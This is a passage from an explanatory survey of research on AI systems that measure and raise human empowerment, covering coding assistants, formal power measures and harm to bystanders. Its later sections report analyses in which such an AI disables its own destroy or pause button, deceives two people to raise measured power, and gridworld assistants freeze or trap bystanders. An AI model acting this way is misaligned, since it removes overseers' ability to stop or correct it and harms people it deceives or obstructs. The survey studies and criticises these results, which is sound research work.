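*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

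Empower needs only finished programs as training data. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text after the cut. It then finds the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold and trains the assistant to write that much and stop.

Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.3, each given the text before it. Multiplying these gives 0.95 for the first token, 0.86 for the first two, 0.83 for the first three and 0.25 for all four. With a threshold of 0.8, about what Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

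Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment through several approximations:

1. They consider only the programmer's next token and how much information it carries about the future text.
2. This information can't exceed the entropy of the token, so they use the entropy as an upper limit.
3. They don't know how likely the programmer is to write each token, so they use a language model's probabilities.
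4. Entropy is an average over all the tokens the programmer might write, but they estimate it from the one in the program.

The upper limit implies that the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write predictable text, but unpredictable text isn't always important. A programmer might be equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum". That choice adds one bit of information to the text but doesn't change how the program runs. Empower would stop there as readily as at a decision about what the program should do. It also never calculates what the programmer can achieve afterwards, so it avoids taking over influential choices but doesn't directly create new ones.

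For training, Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. The language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote these solutions and also played the programmer in the main simulation, so the "human" text came from an AI. On 554 new problems, the simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with an assistant given ordinary training on the same programs. With the smallest assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Empower's success rate was more than double that of the best alternative.

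Ellis and colleagues also scored how much work the programmer had to do. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.999 raised to the power of 0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written. A correct program that required reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 would score about 0.82. Empower had the highest score on this measure too. Limiting an untrained assistant to ten tokens produced a similar acceptance rate in some cases, but fewer correct programs.

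Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then with two assistants for 15 minutes each. One assistant used Empower with a much lower threshold of 1/16. The other was the same model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
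| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference (p = 0.015), acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletions (p = 0.012) are probably not due to chance, but the difference in relevance (p = 0.24) could easily be. Empower's suggestions were about half as long and much less frequent, so participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study is good evidence that people prefer this kind of help, but weaker evidence about whether it gives them more power, because none of these results shows whether participants could write a wider range of programs.

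The same mathematics applies to the AI's own actions. Ellis and colleagues report that *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that AI agents' effective empowerment on web tasks was highly correlated with their performance. This measure could help us track how capable AI agents are becoming but, like any measure of the AI alone, it doesn't show whether people benefit. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would create a general power-seeking agent.

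### Influence over things nobody cares about

Capacity includes every difference a person could make, whether or not it matters to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this can badly mislead an assistant. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant must choose between two interfaces.

One interface is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each of the three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, and the capacity is 9 bits. The other interface takes the person to any goal they choose. They can go to one of the four goals at any one step, or never go, which gives 13 possible histories and a capacity of about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would therefore provide the switches, and the person would never reach a goal. Adding more switches increases the gap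 without limit.

Effective empowerment gives the right answer here as long as the person ignores the useless switches. Their actions then carry 0 bits with the board and 2 bits with the other interface. The measure fails, though, if the assistant mixes up the controls. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and it delivers the right drink nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. If people want tea and coffee equally often, their choices carry 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped, people who press "tea" get coffee or nothing, and nobody gets the drink they asked for, but their choices still carry 0.9 bits.

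Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) noticed the same problem with scrambled keyboards. They proposed also rewarding an interface when people's commands are consistent, assuming that commands become more erratic when controls are confusing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to check directly whether people reach their goals, which requires a list of possible goals.

The measures don't always disagree this much. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had mixed up the controls. People pursuing their goals used 85 per cent of the available capacity on average, but only 57.8 per cent of the environments had their highest capacity in the state where people's actions carried the most information.

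Some of the choices people value most also reduce their options. Myers and colleagues mention couples who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them from becoming parents.

Both kinds of empowerment also take the AI's policy as given, as Stavrianos's version of POWER does. If the guardian always complies, the person's capacity is 2 bits, as with the toolmaker's machine. If it refuses one request in ten at random, the capacity is about 1.63 bits, and if it always refuses, the capacity is 0. None of these numbers reflects how easily the guardian could change its policy. In the thermostat example, too, if the AI stopped tossing its coin and always chose the same setting, the person would regain a full bit of empowerment, but only for as long as the AI left its setting alone.

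## Human power as the range of goals people can attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) estimate how reliably a person could attain each goal they might have, then combine the estimates into a measure of the person's power. Channel capacity, by contrast, rises even if the person gains only useless switches. Heitzig and Potham propose building AI systems that act to raise their measure across a whole population, without trying to learn what any particular person wants.

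The idea comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed for judging how well people's lives are going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, this means considering what people are able to do and be, and not only the resources they have, because some people can do more than others with the same resources. For example, a free bus pass is of little use to someone in a village without buses. The approach is more a flexible framework than a precise theory, so Heitzig and Potham had to choose the mathematics themselves.

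### How well a person could attain one goal

In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world. "Being at home" is the set of all states in which the person is at home. A person's goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 if they have already attained the goal. Otherwise,

C = γ × (the average of C in the next state),

where γ is the person's discount factor, and C is 0 if the process ends without the goal. C is therefore the discounted probability of attaining the goal. With a γ of 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to attain in three steps has a C of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

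To calculate the average, the AI needs a model of what a person with each goal would do, including their habits, mistakes and what they expect of others. This model lets the measure avoid a fault in effective empowerment, which gave the drinks machine the same score whether or not its wires were swapped. With swapped wires, people who want tea never get it, so their capability for tea falls from 0.9 to 0.

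Heitzig and Potham derive part of this definition from axioms. C must depend only on the probabilities of what happens, must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and must be below 1 until the person attains the goal. C must also be calculable one step at a time, so that better prospects in the next state always raise it, and a comparison between two gambles must ignore whatever they have in common. These axioms require C to be some kind of average over next states, but they don't require the plain average. Heitzig and Potham chose the plain average and the constant discount factor for simplicity, and they call this a pragmatic choice.

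The most contestable of these axioms is that only the probabilities of what happens matter. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher, either by her own free choice or because an official chose for her. Following Sen, Foster distinguishes the opportunities people have from the process that leads to the life they end up with, and thinks a flawed process may change our evaluation even if the result is the same. If the official would have given Jill any job she wanted, her capability for every job is 1, although she decides nothing. The measure could reflect her lack of choice only if deciding for herself were one of her possible goals.

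### From goals to bits

A person's individual power, I, combines their capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The sum runs over the possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham recommend a ζ of 2.

Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, each a possible goal. Their power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Another person can choose between two coin tosses, one leading to outcome 1 or 2 and the other to outcome 3 or 4. This person can attain any of four goals with probability ½, so their power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Channel capacity is the same for both people, because in each case the outcome shows which action the person took.

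| Situation | Channel capacity (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| A choice of two coin tosses between different outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| A choice of four certain outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| A random draw from four outcomes, whatever the person does | 0 | −2 |

These figures leave out discounting and the goal of staying in the starting state.

In the five test cases, where every action is certain to work, individual power equals channel capacity, so the persuader again scores the same as the toolmaker. The calculation covers all four possible goals, whichever one the person now has. Like channel capacity, it takes the AI's policy as given. If the guardian refused one request in ten at random, the person would still have about 1.78 bits of individual power.

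Each part of the formula follows from different axioms:

1. The AI must treat all goals alike, ignore goals that the person can't attain, and compare situations only by the capabilities that differ. Power is then an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.
2. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. The terms must therefore grow faster than C itself.
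3. Reducing every capability by the same proportion must not change which of two situations gives more power. This leaves only C^ζ.
4. Power over unrelated matters must add up. Someone who can choose one of four meals and one of two films has 2 + 1 = 3 bits. This forces the logarithm.

Moving capability towards the more attainable goal does not always seem to increase power. Suppose a student could get into medical school with probability 0.6 if they wanted to, and into law school with probability 0.4. If an AI changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the student's measured power rises from about −0.94 to −0.29 bits. But a student who wanted to study law might reasonably complain that the AI had almost decided their career for them.

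Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ to 2 compares a person who can bring about any of k outcomes with one whose outcome is entirely random. The first has log₂ k bits of power and the second has (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They see these situations as opposites, so the two values should be equally far from 0, which requires ζ = 2. The argument fits poorly with another of their axioms, that every state must belong to some possible goal. Under that axiom a person has always attained at least one goal, so their power can't be negative.

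### Should every goal count the same?

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the only way to rank freedom that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the available options, a principle they call naive. Foster calls this ranking profoundly arbitrary. By this standard, Jill has more freedom if she can choose among three jobs she would hate than if her only option is the job she loves.

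When all goals are certain to be attainable, Heitzig and Potham's measure is the logarithm of the number of goals. Jill would have about 1.58 bits of power with the three jobs she hates and 0 with the one she loves. Sen defined capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people value and "have reason to value". Heitzig and Potham keep his concern with ability but drop this condition.

Judging a set of options only by its best member gives the other options no value. Foster describes a middle way for people who don't yet know what they will prefer. Suppose Jill might end up preferring teaching or engineering. One set of options gives her at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference she might come to have, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. She then gains from having both careers open to her, but not from a third that she would never want. If she might come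 to have any preference, one set ranks above another only if it contains all of the other's options, much like Tarsney's relation of inclusion. The drawback is that many sets can't be ranked.

Heitzig and Potham treat goals alike because people's goals change, their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them, and an AI that acts on a wrong idea of what people want could do a lot of harm. They suggest that designers could instead weight each goal by the AI's current estimate of how likely the person is to have it, which would make the AI more like an ordinary assistant. These weights would reflect what people probably want, which still isn't the same as what they have reason to value.

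The result also depends on how finely the list divides goals. A person who can have tea or coffee has 1 bit, or 2 bits if the list distinguishes three kinds of coffee. Heitzig and Potham recognise that this allows mistakes and manipulation, and consider making every state of the world a separate goal, so nobody has to write a list. But every setting of the useless switches would then count as a goal, and the problem with channel capacity would return.

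### Adding up power across people

The power of a population, P, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) is a positive number. If ξ is 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a person with 2 bits adds 1/4. A smaller sum means more power, so the AI can usually do most good by helping whoever has least.

The axioms behind this formula require the AI to treat people alike and to count every gain in someone's power as good. Adding an infinitely powerful person must make no difference. Another axiom, inequality aversion, is borrowed from welfare economics and requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increase the total. The same formula follows if, instead of inequality aversion, we require that some losses to one person can't be made up for by any gain to an equally powerful person.

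Heitzig and Potham work out when gains to other people cannot outweigh the loss of someone's last bit. Suppose one person would fall from 1 bit to 0, and k others, who also have 1 bit each, would gain. No gain to the others can outweigh the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. A ξ of 1 therefore protects the person against one other. With two others, the sum is 3 × ½ = 1.5 before the change. If both rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so P rises and the AI should take away the person's last choice. A ξ of 2 protects the person against three others, and a ξ of 3 against seven. Protecting one person against the rest of humanity would require a ξ of about 33 if everyone had 1 bit.

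The protection is stronger if the others already have plenty of power. With a ξ of 1, even unlimited gains for 512 people who start with 10 bits each would not make up for one person losing their last bit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, gives a less extreme comparison. If someone with many options loses one, giving two more to an equally powerful person makes up for the loss, but a person with twice as many options would need five more.

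Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. This aversion still doesn't guarantee equal shares. Suppose an AI can divide one unit of a resource between two people, and a share of m gives m² bits. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit and a sum of about 1.68. Giving everything to one person produces a lower sum, 1 + ½ = 1.5, so the AI should do that.

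Oddly, adding a person with any finite power also increases the sum and lowers P. If we applied the formula to a growing population, every birth would count as a loss of human power. Heitzig and Potham model a fixed set of people, but they expect questions about population to arise if anyone uses the measure on a large scale.

### Power over time, and acting on it

The AI's objective is the long-term power of the population, L:

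L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ].

The sum runs over future times t, E is the average over possible futures, and γ_r is the AI's own discount factor. Times when people have little power add large penalties. With η (eta) and ρ (rho) both equal to 1 and no discounting, having 2 bits at two successive times is better than having 1 bit and then 3. A coin toss between 0 and 4 bits is worth only as much as a guaranteed 0.9 bits or so.

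The axioms allow an AI that dislikes risk and ups and downs in people's power, is indifferent to them, or prefers them. Heitzig and Potham chose parameter values that make it dislike both. The axioms do require the AI to be impatient, giving more weight to power that people have sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, people's power 500 steps from now counts less than a hundredth as much as their power now. In a profile on an online forum, Heitzig claims to value the future as much as the present, so this axiom presumably doesn't express a moral conviction.

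The AI then prefers actions that lead to more long-term power, but doesn't always take the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power the AI expects from it and β sets how strongly the AI maximises. With a β of 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and fully maximising it might drive whatever it misses to an extreme. However, the AI will sometimes knowingly take a bad action. The 2025 paper points out that if one available switch destroyed the world, such an AI would have some chance of flipping it.

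### Menus, orders and commitments

An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI would limit the number, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their example, a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option, where β now describes the person. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). If β is 3 and ζ is 2, this is 19 options, which give the person about 2.4 bits of power, while a hundred options would give only 1.5. But even with 19 options the person picks the wrong one nearly half the time, so the best number by this measure might still be overwhelming.

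The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do A or B but gives the wrong order one time in ten, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys immediately, the person's capability for the task they want is 0.891. If it asks them to confirm once, and starts again when the two answers differ, the capability is 0.964. Asking twice reduces it slightly, to 0.958, because of the delay, so the AI should ask once. In the 2025 paper, the AI asked twice, but the paper's formula didn't discount the final, successful round.

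An AI can also increase a person's power by making commitments. Suppose it can do A or B and gives the person two buttons. If it labels them and commits to doing the labelled action, a careful person has 1 bit of power. If it leaves them unlabelled, the person presses one at random and attains either goal with probability 1/2, so their power is −1 bit. If it does A without asking, their power is 0 bits. An AI that follows this measure would therefore prefer labelling the buttons most, deciding for the person second, and offering unlabelled buttons least.

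It would also restrict some dangerous choices. In an example from the 2025 paper, an AI could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds to the person's options, but taking it would remove nearly all of them. If the person can attain 100 goals while awake and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at each step is below about one in a million.

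Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how people with different goals would move, and then how to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help without guessing what the person wants. But with only one person, the experiment couldn't test whether the objective divides power fairly between people, and the robot had no opportunity to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

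### The pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham examined whether such an AI would let people stop it. A person can use one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it, but the AI can disable either. A working button adds to what the person can do, but the person can attain fewer goals while the AI is paused, and destroying it makes that loss permanent.

For most of the parameters considered, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. In a numerical example, the person can effectively attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working as long as it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. It accepts a much smaller chance of being destroyed. In the 2025 paper's example, where the person can also attain 100 goals with the AI's help, the AI always disables the destroy button if it expects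 a 1 per cent chance of destruction at each step. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it leaves the button working only if the person could attain at least about 92 goals without the AI's help.

The AI therefore resists being stopped more strongly the more people depend on it. By Heitzig and Potham's equations, if a person could attain only 50 goals without the AI, it would disable even the pause button once it expected the person to use the button more than about 1 per cent of the time. People who had gradually handed over their work and institutions to such an AI would find it harder to pause when they had most reason to want that option.

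The calculation also leaves out why people want to stop the AI. One common reason would be that they think it is wrong about how much it helps them. But the AI compares 100 goals with 90 using its own model of the world, so if the model's estimate of the AI's usefulness is too high, the AI will disable the buttons because of that error.

### When measured power rises at people's expense

Heitzig and Potham's AI might gain more power than the people it helps. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each containing five switches that control different aspects of the world. Two of the switches have labels that people can read, and three have labels that only the AI can read. The AI gives a person the two readable switches and moves on, because handing over switches the person can't use would only delay it. After ten boxes, the person controls 20 aspects of the world and the AI controls 30. If each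 new box opened only after the AI had flipped the switches it kept, it would flip them without knowing whether the person would approve.

The AI might also mislead people about one another. Two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect, with these chances of attaining their goals:

| Choices | Chance for each person |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the cooperator |
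| Both defect | 1/6 each |

If they have correct beliefs about each other, one will defect and the other will cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, their combined power is then −log₂(1 + 9) ≈ −3.3 bits. But suppose the AI makes each believe that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, since a chance of 1/3 is better than 1/6. By deceiving them both, the AI has raised their combined power by 1.5 bits, to about −1.8 bits.

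Heitzig and Potham report both these results and the resistance to destruction. They argue that it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. They also call it debatable whether an AI's gain in power is a problem if people gain power too. In some cases it plausibly is not, since few people would object to Bales's cancer researcher becoming rich. To remedy the deception, they suggest penalising the AI when people are wrong about how others behave.

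Their general defence is circular, however, because a rise in the measure can't show that the measure captures human power. For example, each of the deceived pair would do better by defecting if they knew the truth, so the AI is getting them to do something they would not otherwise do, which is power over them in Dahl's sense. That power may be benevolent, but the formula has no term for it. It also has no term for the 30 switches that the AI keeps, because it takes the AI's policy as given. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make the AI plan for a small chance of its own failure or corruption, but this isn't part of the basic measure.

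Adding up what individuals can do separately can also hide a loss of shared power, as with the tenants and their rent. Suppose a country holds a referendum in which each voter raises their side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.500001. If an AI replaced the vote with a coin toss, each citizen would lose about six millionths of a bit of power. If it also added a fifth breakfast option to everyone's usual four, each would gain 0.32 bits, and measured human power would rise. But the citizens could have decided the question together, and now they can't, which is a small case of what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the power of groups as well as individuals. Doing so would capture this loss, though someone would have to decide which groups count.

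An AI that always aims to increase human power is also worrying because its goal, the long-term power of all humanity, is very broad. Bales thinks goals of this kind are the most likely to lead an AI to take control and to treat even minor human interference as a threat. Soft maximisation weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it.

One response is to use the measure only as a limit. Heitzig and Potham describe a rule that lets an AI pursue another task only through actions that it doesn't expect to reduce human power in the long run. Heitzig favours a similar design, in which a fixed algorithm, not a trained model, rules out actions with more than a small probability of reducing human power. This is partly because of experience with a bot that runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Heitzig's instructions tell the bot to increase human empowerment but "not to maximize" it, yet the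 bot frequently tells people that it is trying to maximise it. Such a limit would give the AI less reason to gather power, but it would still permit the AI to exchange the referendum for a fifth breakfast.

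## Help for one person that costs another, and the choice of baseline

Heitzig and Potham's AI would try to raise everyone's power, but most AI assistants work for one person or company. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few available meeting rooms. The manager gains flexibility while everyone else finds it harder to organise their work, even if nobody intended this.

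Such conflicts can arise even when a system is well designed. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten, which empowers people who want information about themselves erased at the expense of those who would search for it or publish it. The people who lose out may also be unable to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but those third parties rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what an AI agent had done.

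### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues model a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. They measure the bystander's power by effective empowerment, the information that the bystander's actions do carry into the future. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows the policy π. The bystander disempowerment that the assistant causes is

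D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π),

where π_ref is a reference policy that the assistant might have followed instead. If D_B is positive, the assistant disempowers the bystander relative to that reference.

A local tradeoff action raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with what the reference policy would do in the same state. Both thresholds are positive. For example, closing a door that the bystander needs would be a local tradeoff action if it also helped the user.

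An assistant that sometimes does this might still help the bystander enough at other times to make up for it. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about the total. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes local tradeoff actions than the reference policy would, counted over the states it visits, with later visits discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two policies. If

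η × δ_B > ε,

then D_B is positive. For example, if η is 3 and each action costs the bystander at least 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 1.2 bits. If the other gains can't exceed 1 bit, the bystander ends up at least 0.2 bits worse off.

This is mostly arithmetic, since a loss larger than any possible gain must leave a net loss. The condition doesn't include the user's gain, δ_U. That gain explains why an assistant trained to help the user would choose such actions, but only experiments can show how often assistants do so.

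### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The baseline was an assistant that acted at random.

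The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could easily be due to chance for the two weaker assistants, but not for the two stronger ones. Since the layouts were the same for both objectives, the bystander's loss depended on what the assistant had learned to do as well as on the space.

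Yang and colleagues then examined some of the worst layouts and found a different mechanism at each level of capability. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could move any box left this one in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

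The power to freeze raised the rate from 58 to 96 per cent for assistants that inferred the user's goal, but the rate fell from 31 to 27 per cent for those that maximised empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first kind treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way, which freezing removed. The second kind calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moved at random, so it had already accounted for those movements and had less reason to stop them. The four-point fall is small enough to be due to chance. The baseline may also matter, because an assistant that acts at random will presumably sometimes freeze the bystander too, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison.

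The rates don't measure how often real assistants disempower bystanders. The program that generated the layouts started the user hemmed in by boxes, so moving boxes mattered more than it would in most places. The rates also count a layout the same whether the bystander lost a little or a lot.

The measurements also differ from the definition. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each of their possible first actions and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has left the boxes, but not what the assistant would do next. If one assistant always opened a door when the bystander approached and another always locked it, the bystander's estimated empowerment would be the same with either assistant until one of them touched the door.

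### Serving both people

One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer than with an assistant that served only the user.

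The sum gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no fact determines whom the assistant should favour. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whoever had less power. Both methods require the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

Groups might do better to share one assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving every user with teams in which each agent served one user. Across 77 scenarios, the users shared resources such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four environments, even when the agents could talk to each other. But a shared agent still has to weigh its users' interests against one another, and a good result for the group doesn't show what each member could have achieved.

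In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, the user did much worse under the joint objective than with their own assistant, but both people did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Whether sharing left the user worse off therefore depends on the baseline we compare the result with.

### Compared with what?

The measured loss to the bystander in the corner depends on the baseline. Suppose moving the box would give the bystander 1 bit of empowerment. A random assistant that moves it half the time would leave the bystander with 0.5 bits on average. An assistant that never moves the box leaves the bystander with 0, so by Yang and colleagues' definition it causes a loss of 0.5 bits. Compared with having no assistant, the loss is 0, because the bystander would have been stuck anyway.

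The next table adds two cases. In one, the bystander is free, but a door is about to lock automatically and the assistant doesn't hold it open. In the other, the assistant books the last meeting room, which the bystander could otherwise have used. The bystander has 1 bit in the good outcome and 0 in the bad one, and a random assistant would prevent the bad outcome half the time.

| What the assistant does | No AI | Random AI | Status quo | What the bystander is entitled to |
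|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bystander trapped | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 if the assistant owes them help, otherwise 0 |
| Lets the door lock | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 if the assistant owes them help, otherwise 0 |
| Books the last room | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 if they had a right to the room, otherwise 0 |

The random baseline gives the same result in every row, so it doesn't distinguish taking something away from failing to help. It also depends on irrelevant details, such as how many useless actions the assistant has. If there were a hundred more of them, a random action would hardly ever move the box, and the measured loss from leaving it there would shrink almost to nothing.

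Random behaviour can also be so destructive that almost any other behaviour looks good by comparison. Suppose a programmer has four options for what to do with a shared codebase, or 2 bits, and a random agent would wreck the codebase half the time, leaving 1 bit on average. A colleague's AI agent that always blocks two of the four options also leaves the programmer with 1 bit, so its measured disempowerment relative to the random agent is 0.

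The choice of reference doesn't affect comparisons between two assistants in the same layout. When we subtract one assistant's D_B from the other's, the reference cancels out, so we can still tell which of them leaves the bystander with more. But the choice does affect the percentages that Yang and colleagues report, because these count how often D_B is above 0.

### Without the AI, or as things are now

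Research on side effects has tested some other baselines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings. When the baseline was the agent's starting state, the agent tried to preserve the status quo. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

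We can avoid this problem by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, but this creates another problem. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened if it had done nothing. Similarly, an assistant penalized for any change in what a bystander could do might free a bystander who was locked in and then lock them in again.

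Krakovna and colleagues prefer a third baseline, in which the agent does nothing for the latest step only. This removes both incentives, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI is driving on a highway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. This baseline also removes good reasons for undoing harm. An agent that has left the front door open has no incentive to close it before the wind knocks over a vase.

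A baseline of "no AI" can mean that the AI never existed or that it stops now, and these give different results once people depend on it. Suppose a person had 1 bit of power before an AI arrived and has 2 bits with its help, but has forgotten how to manage alone and would have 0 if it stopped. The AI then restricts the person to 1 bit. Compared with just before the restriction, the person has lost 1 bit. Compared with never having had the AI, nothing has changed, and compared with switching it off now, the person has gained 1 bit. The last baseline makes an AI look better the more helpless people have become without it, so it seems a poor way to measure gradual disempowerment.

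We also have to decide which AI systems to remove. Suppose two assistants compete for the last meeting room, and either would book it if the other didn't. Removing only one would still leave a bystander without a room, so by this test neither assistant causes a loss, although together they do.

### Counterfactual harm

Philosophers and computer scientists have met the same problems in trying to define harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off someone is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action. The expected harm is the average of

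max(0, U_default − U_actual),

where U is the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. The expected benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive, so average survival doesn't distinguish the treatments. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, and treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

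The same method could improve measures of disempowerment. If an assistant gives a bystander an extra bit half the time and takes one away half the time, D_B is 0. Applying the method to bits instead of utility would give a benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 0.5, and designers could then give the harm more weight. This might reduce the benefit only slightly. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect on symptoms by only 2 per cent.

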